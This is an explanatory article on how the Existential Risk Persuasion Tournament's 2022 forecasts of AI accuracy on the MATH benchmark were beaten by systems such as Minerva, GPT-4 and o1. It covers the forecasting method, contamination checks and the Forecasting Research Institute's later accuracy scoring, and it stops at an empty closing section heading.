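# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of AI accuracy on the MATH benchmark, and how they were beaten

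## What was the MATH benchmark, and what did the tournament ask about it?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, organized it. The 169 participants answered questions about threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. It will take decades to learn many of the answers, so FRI also included shorter-term questions that let it check the forecasters' accuracy sooner. One of these was about MATH, a collection of competition problems for high school students. AI researchers use it as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing systems. AI systems later did far better on it than the typical participant expected.

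### The problems

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from decades of American mathematics contests. The contests include the AMC 10 and AMC 12, which large numbers of students take, and the AIME, a harder contest for those who do well. Most of the problems can't be solved by standard school methods alone, because the solver first has to notice something about the problem.

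Here is an invented example of an easier problem. Two numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 20. What is the sum of their reciprocals? You could solve a quadratic equation to find the numbers, 5 + √5 and 5 − √5, then add their reciprocals. A quicker way is to notice that 1/x + 1/y equals (x + y)/xy, which gives 10/20, or 1/2, without finding the numbers.

The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5 relative to its subject, so a 5 in prealgebra and a 5 in precalculus are not equally hard. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, while AIME problems are level 5.

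Hendrycks and colleagues set aside 7,500 problems for training, each with a full written solution, and kept 5,000 for the test. A system's accuracy is the share of test problems for which it gives the right final answer. According to *MATH Level 5*, by the research group Epoch AI, 1,324 of the test problems are at the top level, a little over a quarter. A system that solved all the others and none of these would score about 74%, so a higher score requires solving at least some of the hardest problems.

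Each reference solution uses a typesetting command to put its final answer in a box, and a computer program compares that answer with the model's boxed answer. The program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same, ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. No human has to judge whether an answer is good enough, which is useful for settling forecasts.

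The drawback of grading only final answers is that reasoning earns no credit. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which a model had to find the smallest value of an expression. It wrote a series of false inequalities but still got full marks because it arrived at the correct answer, 8. Accuracy on MATH therefore measures how often a model gets the right answer, which is a different skill from writing out a proof.

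### What people and machines scored in 2021

To get a rough idea of how well people do on MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen test problems to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who does not like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. One who was ambivalent about it got 13, and two who like it got 14 and 15. A student with a perfect AMC 10 score and several appearances at the US national olympiad got 18. A three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the top contest for high school students, also got 18 and made only arithmetic errors.

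People later often quoted the 40% and 90% scores, but there is some reason to doubt both. With only 20 problems, someone who gets 18 right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The scores also reflect a limit of three minutes a problem, without a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts could in principle score 100% given enough time.

Language models scored far lower. The best result was 6.9%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). The researchers trained it first on 23 gigabytes of extra mathematics (about 100,000 Khan Academy exercises and 5 million computer-generated ones) and then on the MATH training problems. Even so, it solved only about 15% of the level 1 problems and 4% of those at level 5. GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2% with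 none of this extra training and only eight solved examples before each question.

GPT-2's accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out a solution before answering, probably because an early mistake made the later steps wrong too. In another experiment, the researchers gave a smaller GPT-2 the entire official solution except for the final answer, and it still got only about 40% of the problems right.

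In 2021 the usual way to improve a language model was to make it bigger, which worked on most text tasks but barely helped on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%, and one can reconstruct this estimate from their scores. The smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters, got 5.4%, and a version with 1.5 billion got 6.9%. Fifteen times the parameters therefore added 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, which gives roughly 10<sup>35</sup> parameters.

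Nobody will ever build that model. The estimate also extends a line across 26 orders of magnitude from a few scores, all between 5% and 7%, and it holds everything except size fixed, as the researchers made clear. They concluded that real progress on MATH would require new algorithms, not just larger models, but they didn't forecast how soon those algorithms might come.

Readers at the time focused on how difficult MATH was. About fifteen months before the XPT opened, the newsletter Import AI (2021) welcomed the benchmark as a test that large models could not solve, and judged them "a long, long way from solving it."

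### Who took part in the tournament

FRI recruited superforecasters and domain experts. The superforecasters were generalists with a record of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's earlier forecasting tournaments. FRI chose the experts for their knowledge of a risk area such as AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. Two analysts sorted the expert applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

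The sources differ on how many of the 169 participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 reports list 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while some of its 2023 forum posts, including *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, list 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The later count is preferable.

Few of the experts specialized in AI, which matters more for MATH. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes the sample of AI specialists as small on two other AI questions, about the cost and the efficiency of training. About two-thirds of the experts who answered specialized in either AI or existential risk generally, and the rest worked in other fields. A figure for "experts" on an AI question may therefore include specialists in pandemics or nuclear weapons, so one has to check whether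 it covers all the experts or only the AI specialists.

The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) quote the tournament report as saying that about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement. Another commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody tested this, and such openness would matter more for forecasts of human extinction than for forecasts of a test score.

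### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then compared forecasts and reasons within their own group, either superforecasters or experts. After that, they debated in teams that mixed the two groups. They could revise their forecasts until forecasting closed on October 31, 2022.

An ordinary forecasting tournament pays whoever turns out to be right, which fails when the question is whether humanity survives to 2100. A few months before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes far too slowly and that good substitutes for it are hard to find. FRI therefore rewarded not only accuracy but also things it could observe sooner. It paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales, the written reasons behind a forecast, and who also predicted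 well what other participants would forecast. The hope was that people who understand other people's views and can change them might also be the ones to trust about the distant future.

A question about 2024 needs no such substitute, because the forecasts can be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) explains that FRI included short-run questions to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the far future. The MATH question was one of 172 in that design.

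The MATH question was also one of 172, so an XPT forecast on it is best read as a considered judgment by someone with a lot else to do. Participants commenting under FRI's announcement recalled slow exchanges in comment threads, hastily written notes, and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had spent roughly 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. These are a few people's recollections, but they fit the main result, reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), that four months of discussion hardly moved either side on the existential threats themselves.

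### The question about MATH

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what the state-of-the-art accuracy on MATH would be, that is, the highest share of the problems that any eligible AI system had solved. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who helped create MATH and closely follows forecasts about it, gives the target years as 2024 and 2030 in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The companion AI questions that Hadshar lists ask about progress "by the end of" such years. The file QuestionInfo.csv in FRI's *xpt-lib* repository contains the full text of the questions, the resolution criteria (the rules, fixed in advance, for settling each question) and the clarifications sent to forecasters.

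The answer can depend on which systems are eligible. Steinhardt had been commissioning his own forecasts since 2021, for June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. They were for the highest credibly claimed accuracy of any machine learning system that had not trained on the test problems. A reader commented under Steinhardt's post that GPT-4 did much better when it could write and run code, and asked why that should not count.

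One of the people who had collected the human scores replied that many AIME problems become far easier with a powerful calculator, because a short script can try a thousand candidate answers and keep the one that works. Solving them that way no longer tests problem-solving. The students had worked without calculators, as contestants in the AMC and AIME do. This argument makes sense if the aim is to compare machines with people, but someone who only cares what AI systems can get done would let them use the tools. The calculator ban belonged to the series of questions that Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus ran. The XPT had its own criteria, so one should not assume that the ban or the June dates applied there too.

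The date of a forecast also matters. The median entry date was in July 2022 for initial forecasts and in October for final ones. Just as the initial forecasts were coming due, a new model called Minerva raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50%, and only some participants had seen this result when they answered.

### Reading a forecast in percentiles

Participants did not simply name a score. On questions with a numerical answer, FRI asked for five values: the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A percentile here is the accuracy that the forecaster thinks the best system has a given chance of falling below. Suppose someone makes these entries for some future year (the numbers are invented):

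| Percentile | Accuracy entered | What the forecaster believes |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 30% | 1 chance in 20 of a result below 30% |
| 25th | 45% | 1 chance in 4 of a result below 45% |
| 50th (median) | 55% | Even odds of a result above or below 55% |
| 75th | 65% | 1 chance in 4 of a result above 65% |
| 95th | 80% | 1 chance in 20 of a result above 80% |

This person gives a 50% chance that the result will land between 45% and 65%, and a 90% chance that it will land between 30% and 80%. If the best system scores 70%, the median was 15 points too low, but the forecast as a whole was fine, since it gave a 25% chance to scores above 65%. A score of 90% would be more surprising, because the forecaster gave only a 5% chance to scores above 80%. Even good forecasters should see a result above the top of their 90% range on about one question in twenty. If it happens much more often, their ranges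 are too low or too narrow.

A group's median forecast is the middle value of its members' medians. If five people give medians of 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 90%, the group's median is 55%, and it would still be 55% if the highest forecast were 99%. The group's 95th percentile is likewise the middle value of its members' 95th percentiles. Different people may be in the middle on the two measures, so the group's range may not match any single member's.

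## What did the forecasters predict, and what accuracy did AI reach?

By the end of the tournament, the XPT's AI experts had a median forecast that the best system would solve 80% of MATH by 2024. The superforecasters expected a lower score, and their first forecasts were lower still. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved 94.8%.

### The forecasts for 2024

| Group | Stage | Median | 95th percentile |
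|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Initial (around July 2022) | Below 55% | 55% |
| Superforecasters | Final (around October 2022) | Below 80% | Low 90s |
| AI experts | Final (around October 2022) | 80% | 95% |

The exact figures come from Steinhardt's 2023 review of the forecasts, and the approximate ones are inferences from it. Steinhardt compared the final XPT forecasts with those of the Metaculus crowd in August 2023, which had almost a year of extra information. The crowd gave the 2024 result about a 15% chance of beating the experts' 95th percentile and about a 25% chance of beating the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was therefore below 95% accuracy, probably by two or three points. The gap between their median and their 95th percentile was also wider than the experts' 15 points, so their median was below 80%.

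The AI experts' initial forecasts were only slightly lower than their final ones. But their 80% forecast may come from very few people. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only five AI specialists answered one of the tournament's questions about advanced AI, and nine answered another. If the turnout for MATH was similar, replacing one or two participants could have shifted the median by several points.

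Participants also forecast the record for 2030. A record can't go down, so any 2030 median below 94.8% was already too low in September 2024, more than five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has published the individual forecasts for both years, labeled by stage, in a file called forecasts_anon.csv. Group figures recomputed from this file may differ slightly from those in the tournament report, which FRI attributes to how different statistical programs store very large numbers. FRI's code also excluded a handful of valid forecasts because the forecasting platform sometimes logged the percentiles of a single forecast a few seconds apart.

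### Minerva

The published record on MATH was 6.9%, set by GPT-2 in the original paper, until Google researchers announced Minerva at the end of June 2022. Minerva scored 50.3%.

Minerva is a version of PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The training data kept the formulas, which the usual cleaning of web text tends to destroy. At test time, Minerva was given four worked examples and wrote out its solution step by step. Writing out steps had hurt GPT-2, but it helped this much stronger model. With one attempt per problem, Minerva got 33.6% on MATH, compared with PaLM's 8.8%.

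The other 17 points came from voting. The researchers had Minerva solve each problem dozens of times and took the most common final answer. This can help even when most attempts fail. If a model gets a problem right only 30% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer comes up about 7% of the time, so the right answer easily wins the vote. Voting doesn't help when the model keeps making the same mistake.

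Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated that reaching 40% accuracy on MATH would take around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters if only model size changed. Minerva passed 40% with about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters because its developers also changed the training data and the way the model answered.

The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile was 55%. If they believed the record was still 6.9%, that allowed for an eightfold improvement in about two years, which is not a cautious forecast. But it is very hard to defend if they knew Minerva had reached 50.3%, since it gave only a 5% chance to a gain of more than five points over the same period. The most likely explanation is that most of them had not heard of Minerva. Steinhardt suggests that some may have run out of time in the initial stage, and that the experts may have done better because they saw the result before they answered.

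By October the superforecasters' 95th percentile had risen by almost 40 points. Debate may have contributed, but it hardly changed the forecasts of existential threats, so most of the rise probably came from forecasters adjusting to a published result.

### The reasons participants wrote down

One participant, explaining a forecast for MATH, cited the forecasts that Steinhardt had commissioned in 2021. Those forecasters had predicted 12.7% accuracy for mid-2022, and the result was 50.3%. The participant took that "as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

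That is a sensible lesson, but forecasters can't tell from it how far to raise a forecast. Someone who predicted 55% could heed the warning, raise their forecast to 75%, and still be 20 points too low.

Hadshar collected the teams' wider arguments about AI progress from the questions on advanced AI. Those who expected fast progress pointed to the impressive state of language models and AI's record of beating predictions. They also cited scaling laws, the regular improvement researchers had observed as models grew and trained on more data. Others replied that this put too much weight on the last few years. They thought the scaling laws might stop holding, in which case further progress would need new breakthroughs.

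These arguments were about what would happen over decades, so they do not translate directly into a MATH score for 2024, but the disagreement about scaling still applies. A participant who thought Minerva's gains were the easy ones would expect the record to level off soon, unlike one who expected larger models to keep improving.

### How the record rose

| Date | System | Accuracy | Main changes | Ran code? |
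|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Minerva | 50.3% | Mathematical training text, written steps, voting | No |
| May 2023 | GPT-4, fine-tuned by OpenAI | 69.6% | Stronger base model, training on its own correct solutions, voting | No |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | 84.3% | Calculating and checking answers with code, voting | Yes |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, mathematics version | 91.1% | Specialized training, a second model choosing among 256 attempts | No |
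| September 2024 | o1 | 94.8% | Reinforcement learning on long reasoning | No |

The 69.6% comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-4, meaning they trained it further for a narrower purpose, on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. Minerva had used 26 billion. They also had the model write solutions to MATH's training problems, then trained it on the ones that reached the right answer.

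They meant this last step only to teach the model to put each part of a solution on its own line. Steinhardt suspects that it also raised accuracy, because a similar method had lifted another model from 74% to 82% on a set of grade school problems. He guesses that it added about 8 points, and that GPT-4's larger size and better training added about 11. The smaller amount of mathematical text may have lowered accuracy by a point. These estimates are rough because nobody ran the experiments that would separate the effects.

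In the same paper, the researchers reported a higher score, 78.2%, which they reached by training a second model on human judgments of individual steps and using it to pick the best of many solutions. But they had used 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems in training, which the rules of Steinhardt's series forbade. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* therefore resolved at 69.6% for mid-2023.

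Seven months after the XPT closed, the record was about 15 points above the superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for 2024. It was also ahead of the pace implied by the AI experts' final forecast of 80% at the end of 2024. A straight line from Minerva's score to that forecast passes through about 61% in May 2023. This comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who may have expected fast gains at first and slower ones as the remaining problems got harder.

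The best eligible score by mid-2024 appears to be 91.1%, from a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro specialized for mathematics. The model scored 80.6% with one attempt at each problem, and 91.1% when it made 256 attempts and a second model chose among them. Even the single-attempt score was just above the experts' median forecast, and the higher score was close to the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' forecasts.

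OpenAI's o1 then scored 94.8% with one attempt per problem, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and so makes similar attempts more likely. The model learned to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, in which it could correct mistakes and try other approaches. The version available to the public in September, o1-preview, scored 85.5%. The full model came out in December, so it would have qualified before the end of the year even if only released systems counted.

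In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus forecasters how high the record would be by 2025. The question opened in December 2021, when the record was 6.9%, and resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025.

The experts' median forecast implied that the best system would get one problem in five wrong, but it got only about one in nineteen wrong. Its accuracy was almost certainly above the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and it was just below the experts' 95th percentile.

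After o1, scores had little room to rise. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported 97.3% in January 2025 for R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. A year later, the top three models on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) had 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%, gaps of one problem each on a test of 500. Fourteen models were within twelve problems of the top, and Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, had stopped running the test on new models because it was saturated.

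Of the 60 models on that list, 39 scored above 80%, the experts' median forecast for the best system in 2024. All but three scored above 55%. These counts show how common such scores became, but they don't test the forecasts, because many of the models came out after 2024.

### Did it matter whether code was allowed?

Counting results that relied on running code changes the date when AI passed the experts' forecast, but has little effect on the outcome. The 84.3% of August 2023 came from GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a tool that let it write and run programs. Researchers prompted the model to check each answer with code and to correct its solution if the check failed. They then took a vote over several attempts, giving more weight to answers that had passed the check. If that result counts, AI passed the experts' median for 2024 less than ten months after the tournament closed. If it doesn't,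 AI passed that median in May 2024, with Gemini. Neither Gemini nor o1 ran any code to get its score.

A ban on calculators handicaps a language model. In one failed solution that Vals AI published, the problem was to find the sum of 1/cos²10°, 1/sin²20° and 1/sin²40°. The model managed the part that needs insight, which was finding a good way to rewrite the expression. It then had to add 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, which come to about 9, but it wrote 8 and so gave a final answer of 11 instead of 12.

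### The 500-problem subset

Minerva's score covers the full test of 5,000 problems, but the 69.6% and 94.8% scores cover only 500. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 test problems into their training data and kept a random 500 for testing. Other researchers adopted these 500, now known as MATH-500, and OpenAI used them for o1. The smaller test takes less computation, and it excludes the 4,500 problems that OpenAI had published with human judgments of their solutions, which later models might have trained on.

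A random subset doesn't bias the score up or down, but it makes the score less precise. With 500 problems, the margin of error is about 4 points either way on a score of 69.6% and about 2 points on 94.8%. That is too small to explain the gap between o1's 94.8% and a median forecast of 80%. The experts' 95th percentile was 95%, or 475 correct answers, and o1 got 474. It fell within the experts' range by one problem, which is too close to show whether the range was wide enough.

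How a tester runs the benchmark can affect the score as much as the choice of problems. On its own sample of 500 problems, Vals AI measured o1 at 90.4%, 4.4 points below OpenAI's figure. It measured DeepSeek's R1 at 92.2%, about 5 points below DeepSeek's figure. That both scores were lower by a similar amount suggests a difference in method, such as the prompt, the settings or the grading program. Vals AI had replaced the original grading program with one it found more reliable at recognizing correct answers in different formats.

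If 90.4% were the right figure for o1, the experts' median would still be 10 points too low. The superforecasters' final forecast would look somewhat better, since the result would probably be just below their 95th percentile.

### Had the models seen the problems before?

MATH's problems and solutions have been on the internet since 2021, and many of the problems were online long before that. A model that trained on them could recall an answer instead of working it out. Vals AI raises this possibility about the high scores on its list. Researchers have tested for this kind of recall by checking whether models can recite the problems and by changing the problems to see whether accuracy drops.

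Minerva's developers changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems it had solved, and the model did about as well on the new versions. The sample was small, but a model that had memorized most of its answers should have done noticeably worse.

The evidence of leaks is much stronger for some later models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for a similar-sized Llama model from Meta. The Qwen model completed none of the problems published after its release. It had clearly seen much of the test. This doesn't show what o1 had seen, because OpenAI has not published its training data.

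*MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025) presents two variants of each of 279 of the hardest MATH problems: a simple one that the original method still solves, and a hard one that looks similar but needs a different method. On the hard variants, the accuracy of o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, fell by about 16 percentage points. Some of its mistakes came from applying the familiar method where it no longer worked. This suggests that MATH scores overstate how well these models handle unfamiliar problems. But the hard variants are also more difficult than the originals, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

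New contests are a better check, since models can't have trained on problems that didn't exist yet. OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME exams from early 2024. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% on average, while GPT-4o solved 12%. In July 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on problems far harder than almost anything in MATH. Leaked problems may have added a few points to some MATH scores, but they can't explain these results.

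## How wrong were the forecasts by FRI's own accounting?

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On MATH, superforecasters had given the actual outcome a 9.3% chance, and experts had given it 21.4%.

FRI set this result beside three other AI questions:

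| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year an AI system would first win gold.

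An event given a 21% chance should happen about one time in five, so the MATH result alone is only weak evidence that the experts forecast badly, but four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

The four results were not independent, because better language models raise the scores on all of these tests. At the other extreme, if an Olympiad gold had guaranteed the other three results, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold alone, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The right figures lie between these extremes, probably closer to the second. Either way, the experts gave the four results a higher probability than the superforecasters did, by a factor of about 65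 if the results were independent and about 4 if the gold guaranteed the rest.

### Which MATH score did FRI use?

FRI's summary of its results doesn't state the MATH score behind these probabilities or when it was achieved. It was probably the record at the end of 2024, which was 94.8%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's accuracy prizes as covering questions about 2024 and 2030, the two target years of the MATH question. FRI also used 2024 figures to settle the climate questions. The mid-2025 date in FRI's announcement is the cutoff for the whole set of 38 questions, and the cutoff had to be late enough to include the Olympiad result.

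If FRI did use a score from June 2025, the forecasts look slightly worse. DeepSeek had reported 97.3% by then.

### How five percentiles become one probability

FRI's summary doesn't explain how it turned each participant's five percentiles into a probability, so what follows is a reconstruction.

The chance of any exact score, such as 94.8%, is close to zero, so a more useful figure is the chance a forecaster gave to a score at least that high. Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile was 90% and their 95th was 96%. A score of 94.8% is four-fifths of the way from 90% to 96%, so linear interpolation puts it the same fraction of the way between the two percentiles, at the 91st. The forecaster therefore gave a 9% chance to a score of 94.8% or more.

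FRI must have used a more elaborate method for at least some forecasts. The lowest percentile that participants entered was the 5th, yet the superforecasters' figure for Olympiad gold is 2.3%. To get a number that low, FRI had to either extend forecasts beyond the values people entered or treat some forecasts as giving the outcome no chance.

There is also an apparent contradiction with the group percentiles. The AI experts' 95th percentile for MATH was 95%, which suggests that they gave only about a 5% chance to a score as high as o1's. FRI's figure is four times as large. The likely reason is that FRI averaged the individual probabilities, whereas the group percentile shows only what the person in the middle thought. Here is an invented group of five experts:

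| Expert | 95th percentile | Chance given to a score of 95% or more |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 1% |
| B | 90% | 2% |
| C | 95% | 5% |
| D | 98% | 30% |
| E | 99% | 62% |

The group's 95th percentile is 95%, the median of the second column. The average of the third column is 20%, and nearly all of it comes from D and E. Both numbers are correct, but the 95% describes a typical expert, while the 20% describes an expert picked at random.

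If FRI did average in this way, a few participants probably predicted the result. The headline of *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) continues, "They were all wrong." That is a fair description of the group medians but probably not of every participant.

A lower MATH score could also explain the gap. Linear interpolation between the experts' median of 80% and their 95th percentile of 95% gives a score of about 89.5% a probability of 21.4%. But Gemini had already passed that score in May 2024, so FRI would have needed stricter rules about which results counted. Averaging seems the better explanation, and recalculating the figures from FRI's published individual forecasts would test it.

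One or two people can greatly affect the average of a small group. If only nine AI specialists answered the MATH question, one of them changing a forecast from 5% to 95% would raise the group's average by 10 points.

Medians of small groups can be unstable too. Hadshar reports that FRI asked twice whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Five AI specialists answered during the tournament, with a median of 25%. In a survey over the following months, 23 AI specialists answered, with a median of 5%. The superforecasters' median barely moved, from 2.75% to 3%, although the number answering rose from 34 to 78. Some of the experts may have changed their minds, and the survey didn't reward careful answers. Still, the fivefold drop is a good reason not to treat the 21.4% figure for MATH as a precise measure of what AI experts believed in 2022.

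### Why the experts were not more accurate overall

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate across the 38 questions, even though the experts did better on the AI questions.

FRI found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores are spread) between the most and least accurate groups of participants. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the difference between someone in the middle and someone who beats 57% of the field. The gap was not statistically significant and could easily be luck.

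The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times that amount (0.32 million tonnes), and the experts had expected 60 times that amount (0.60 million).

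The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Perhaps people who specialize in a technology tend to expect a lot from it, in which case the AI experts were partly lucky that their field was the one that advanced quickly. Two fields are too few to tell, and the AI specialists who did well on MATH were generally not the people forecasting the price of hydrogen.

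The four AI outcomes are also a small part of the total. If experts did better by half a standard deviation on each of those four questions and worse by only 0.06 standard deviations on each of the other 34, the two effects would cancel out. The four AI results are therefore more relevant than an overall score for deciding whom to ask about AI, even though there are so few of them.

Older evidence also suggests that the value of expertise varies by subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* examines predictions about world politics that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

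Both XPT groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The forecasters' errors on AI were therefore not a sign that they were bad at forecasting in general.

### Medians, and two rules that need no judgment

When FRI took the median of the participants' forecasts on each question, accuracy was about one standard deviation higher than that of individuals. On a bell curve, that is the difference between an average forecaster and one more accurate than 84% of the group.

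Taking the median of a group's forecasts reduces error when individual errors cancel. If the true value is 100 and five people guess 60, 80, 95, 130 and 170, they are wrong by 33 on average, but their median is wrong by only 5. Errors don't cancel when everyone errs in the same direction. If the guesses are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the average error is 30, and the median is also wrong by 30. Most forecasts on MATH were too low, so taking the median could not help much.

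FRI also compared the participants with two simple rules. The "no-change" rule predicts that things will stay as they are, and the trend rule predicts that they will keep changing at their current rate. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. FRI found weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

This is less embarrassing than it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. If a question asks whether some country will use a nuclear weapon within two years, the no-change forecast is a confident "no", which usually gets a perfect score. A forecaster who leaves a 2% chance of "yes" scores slightly worse almost every time, even if 2% is the right number. The no-change rule does badly only when the event happens, and a set of 38 questions may well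 contain no such case.

On MATH, the no-change rule would have kept the 2024 forecast at Minerva's 50.3%, about 44 points too low.

The trend rule's forecast depends on when the rule is applied. The record rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in about 15 months, and a straight line through those two scores reaches 100% around the end of 2023. In July 2022, the rule would therefore have given a near-perfect score for 2024, which is closer to the actual result than either group's median. In early June, before the Minerva announcement, it would have given 6.9%, because the record had not risen since the benchmark came out. FRI may have used other data, but any version of the rule has this problem when a record rises in a few large jumps.

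### Accuracy and beliefs about existential risk

Karger and colleagues report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI. If either the more worried or the less worried forecasters had been more accurate about 2024, that would have been some reason to trust their view of 2100.

FRI ranked the participants by short-run accuracy, divided them into four equal groups and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

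Forecasting skill and concern about AI could still be related. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant by the usual standard, and luck in the scores shrinks the measured correlation. If the true correlation is 0.25, but skill accounts for only 30% of the variation in scores on these 38 questions, the expected correlation is 0.25 × √0.3, or about 0.14, and FRI's test would fail to detect the relationship more often than not. The 30% is invented, but the scores surely contain a lot of luck. Many of the 38 questions are also related to one another, so they provide less information than 38 independent questions would.

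Longer tests would help only if the two sides give different forecasts. If a worried person and an unworried person both expect a score of 80% on MATH, the actual score can't show which of them is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants agreed considerably more about near-term AI progress than about the risks from AI. Someone who expects very fast progress but believes that people will keep the resulting systems under control would make the same MATH forecast as someone who expects a catastrophe.

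The accuracy score also combines all the subjects, so a participant who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen ends up somewhere in the middle. Ranking people by their AI forecasts alone would make more sense for judging views on AI risk, but a ranking based on a handful of related questions would be even noisier.

There is a little evidence that an advantage on short-run questions is relevant to accuracy on longer-run ones. In the forecasts of world politics from 1988 and 1997, accuracy fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage. AI experts had a short-run advantage in the XPT, which is a slight reason to take their longer-run forecasts seriously. But the older forecasts reached only 25 years ahead, and their topics, proliferation and borders, don't much resemble human extinction.

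The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and some of them divide the groups more sharply. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about the dangers of superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters' median was 1%, and the median among just five AI experts was 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

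## Why were the forecasts too low, and have later ones done better?

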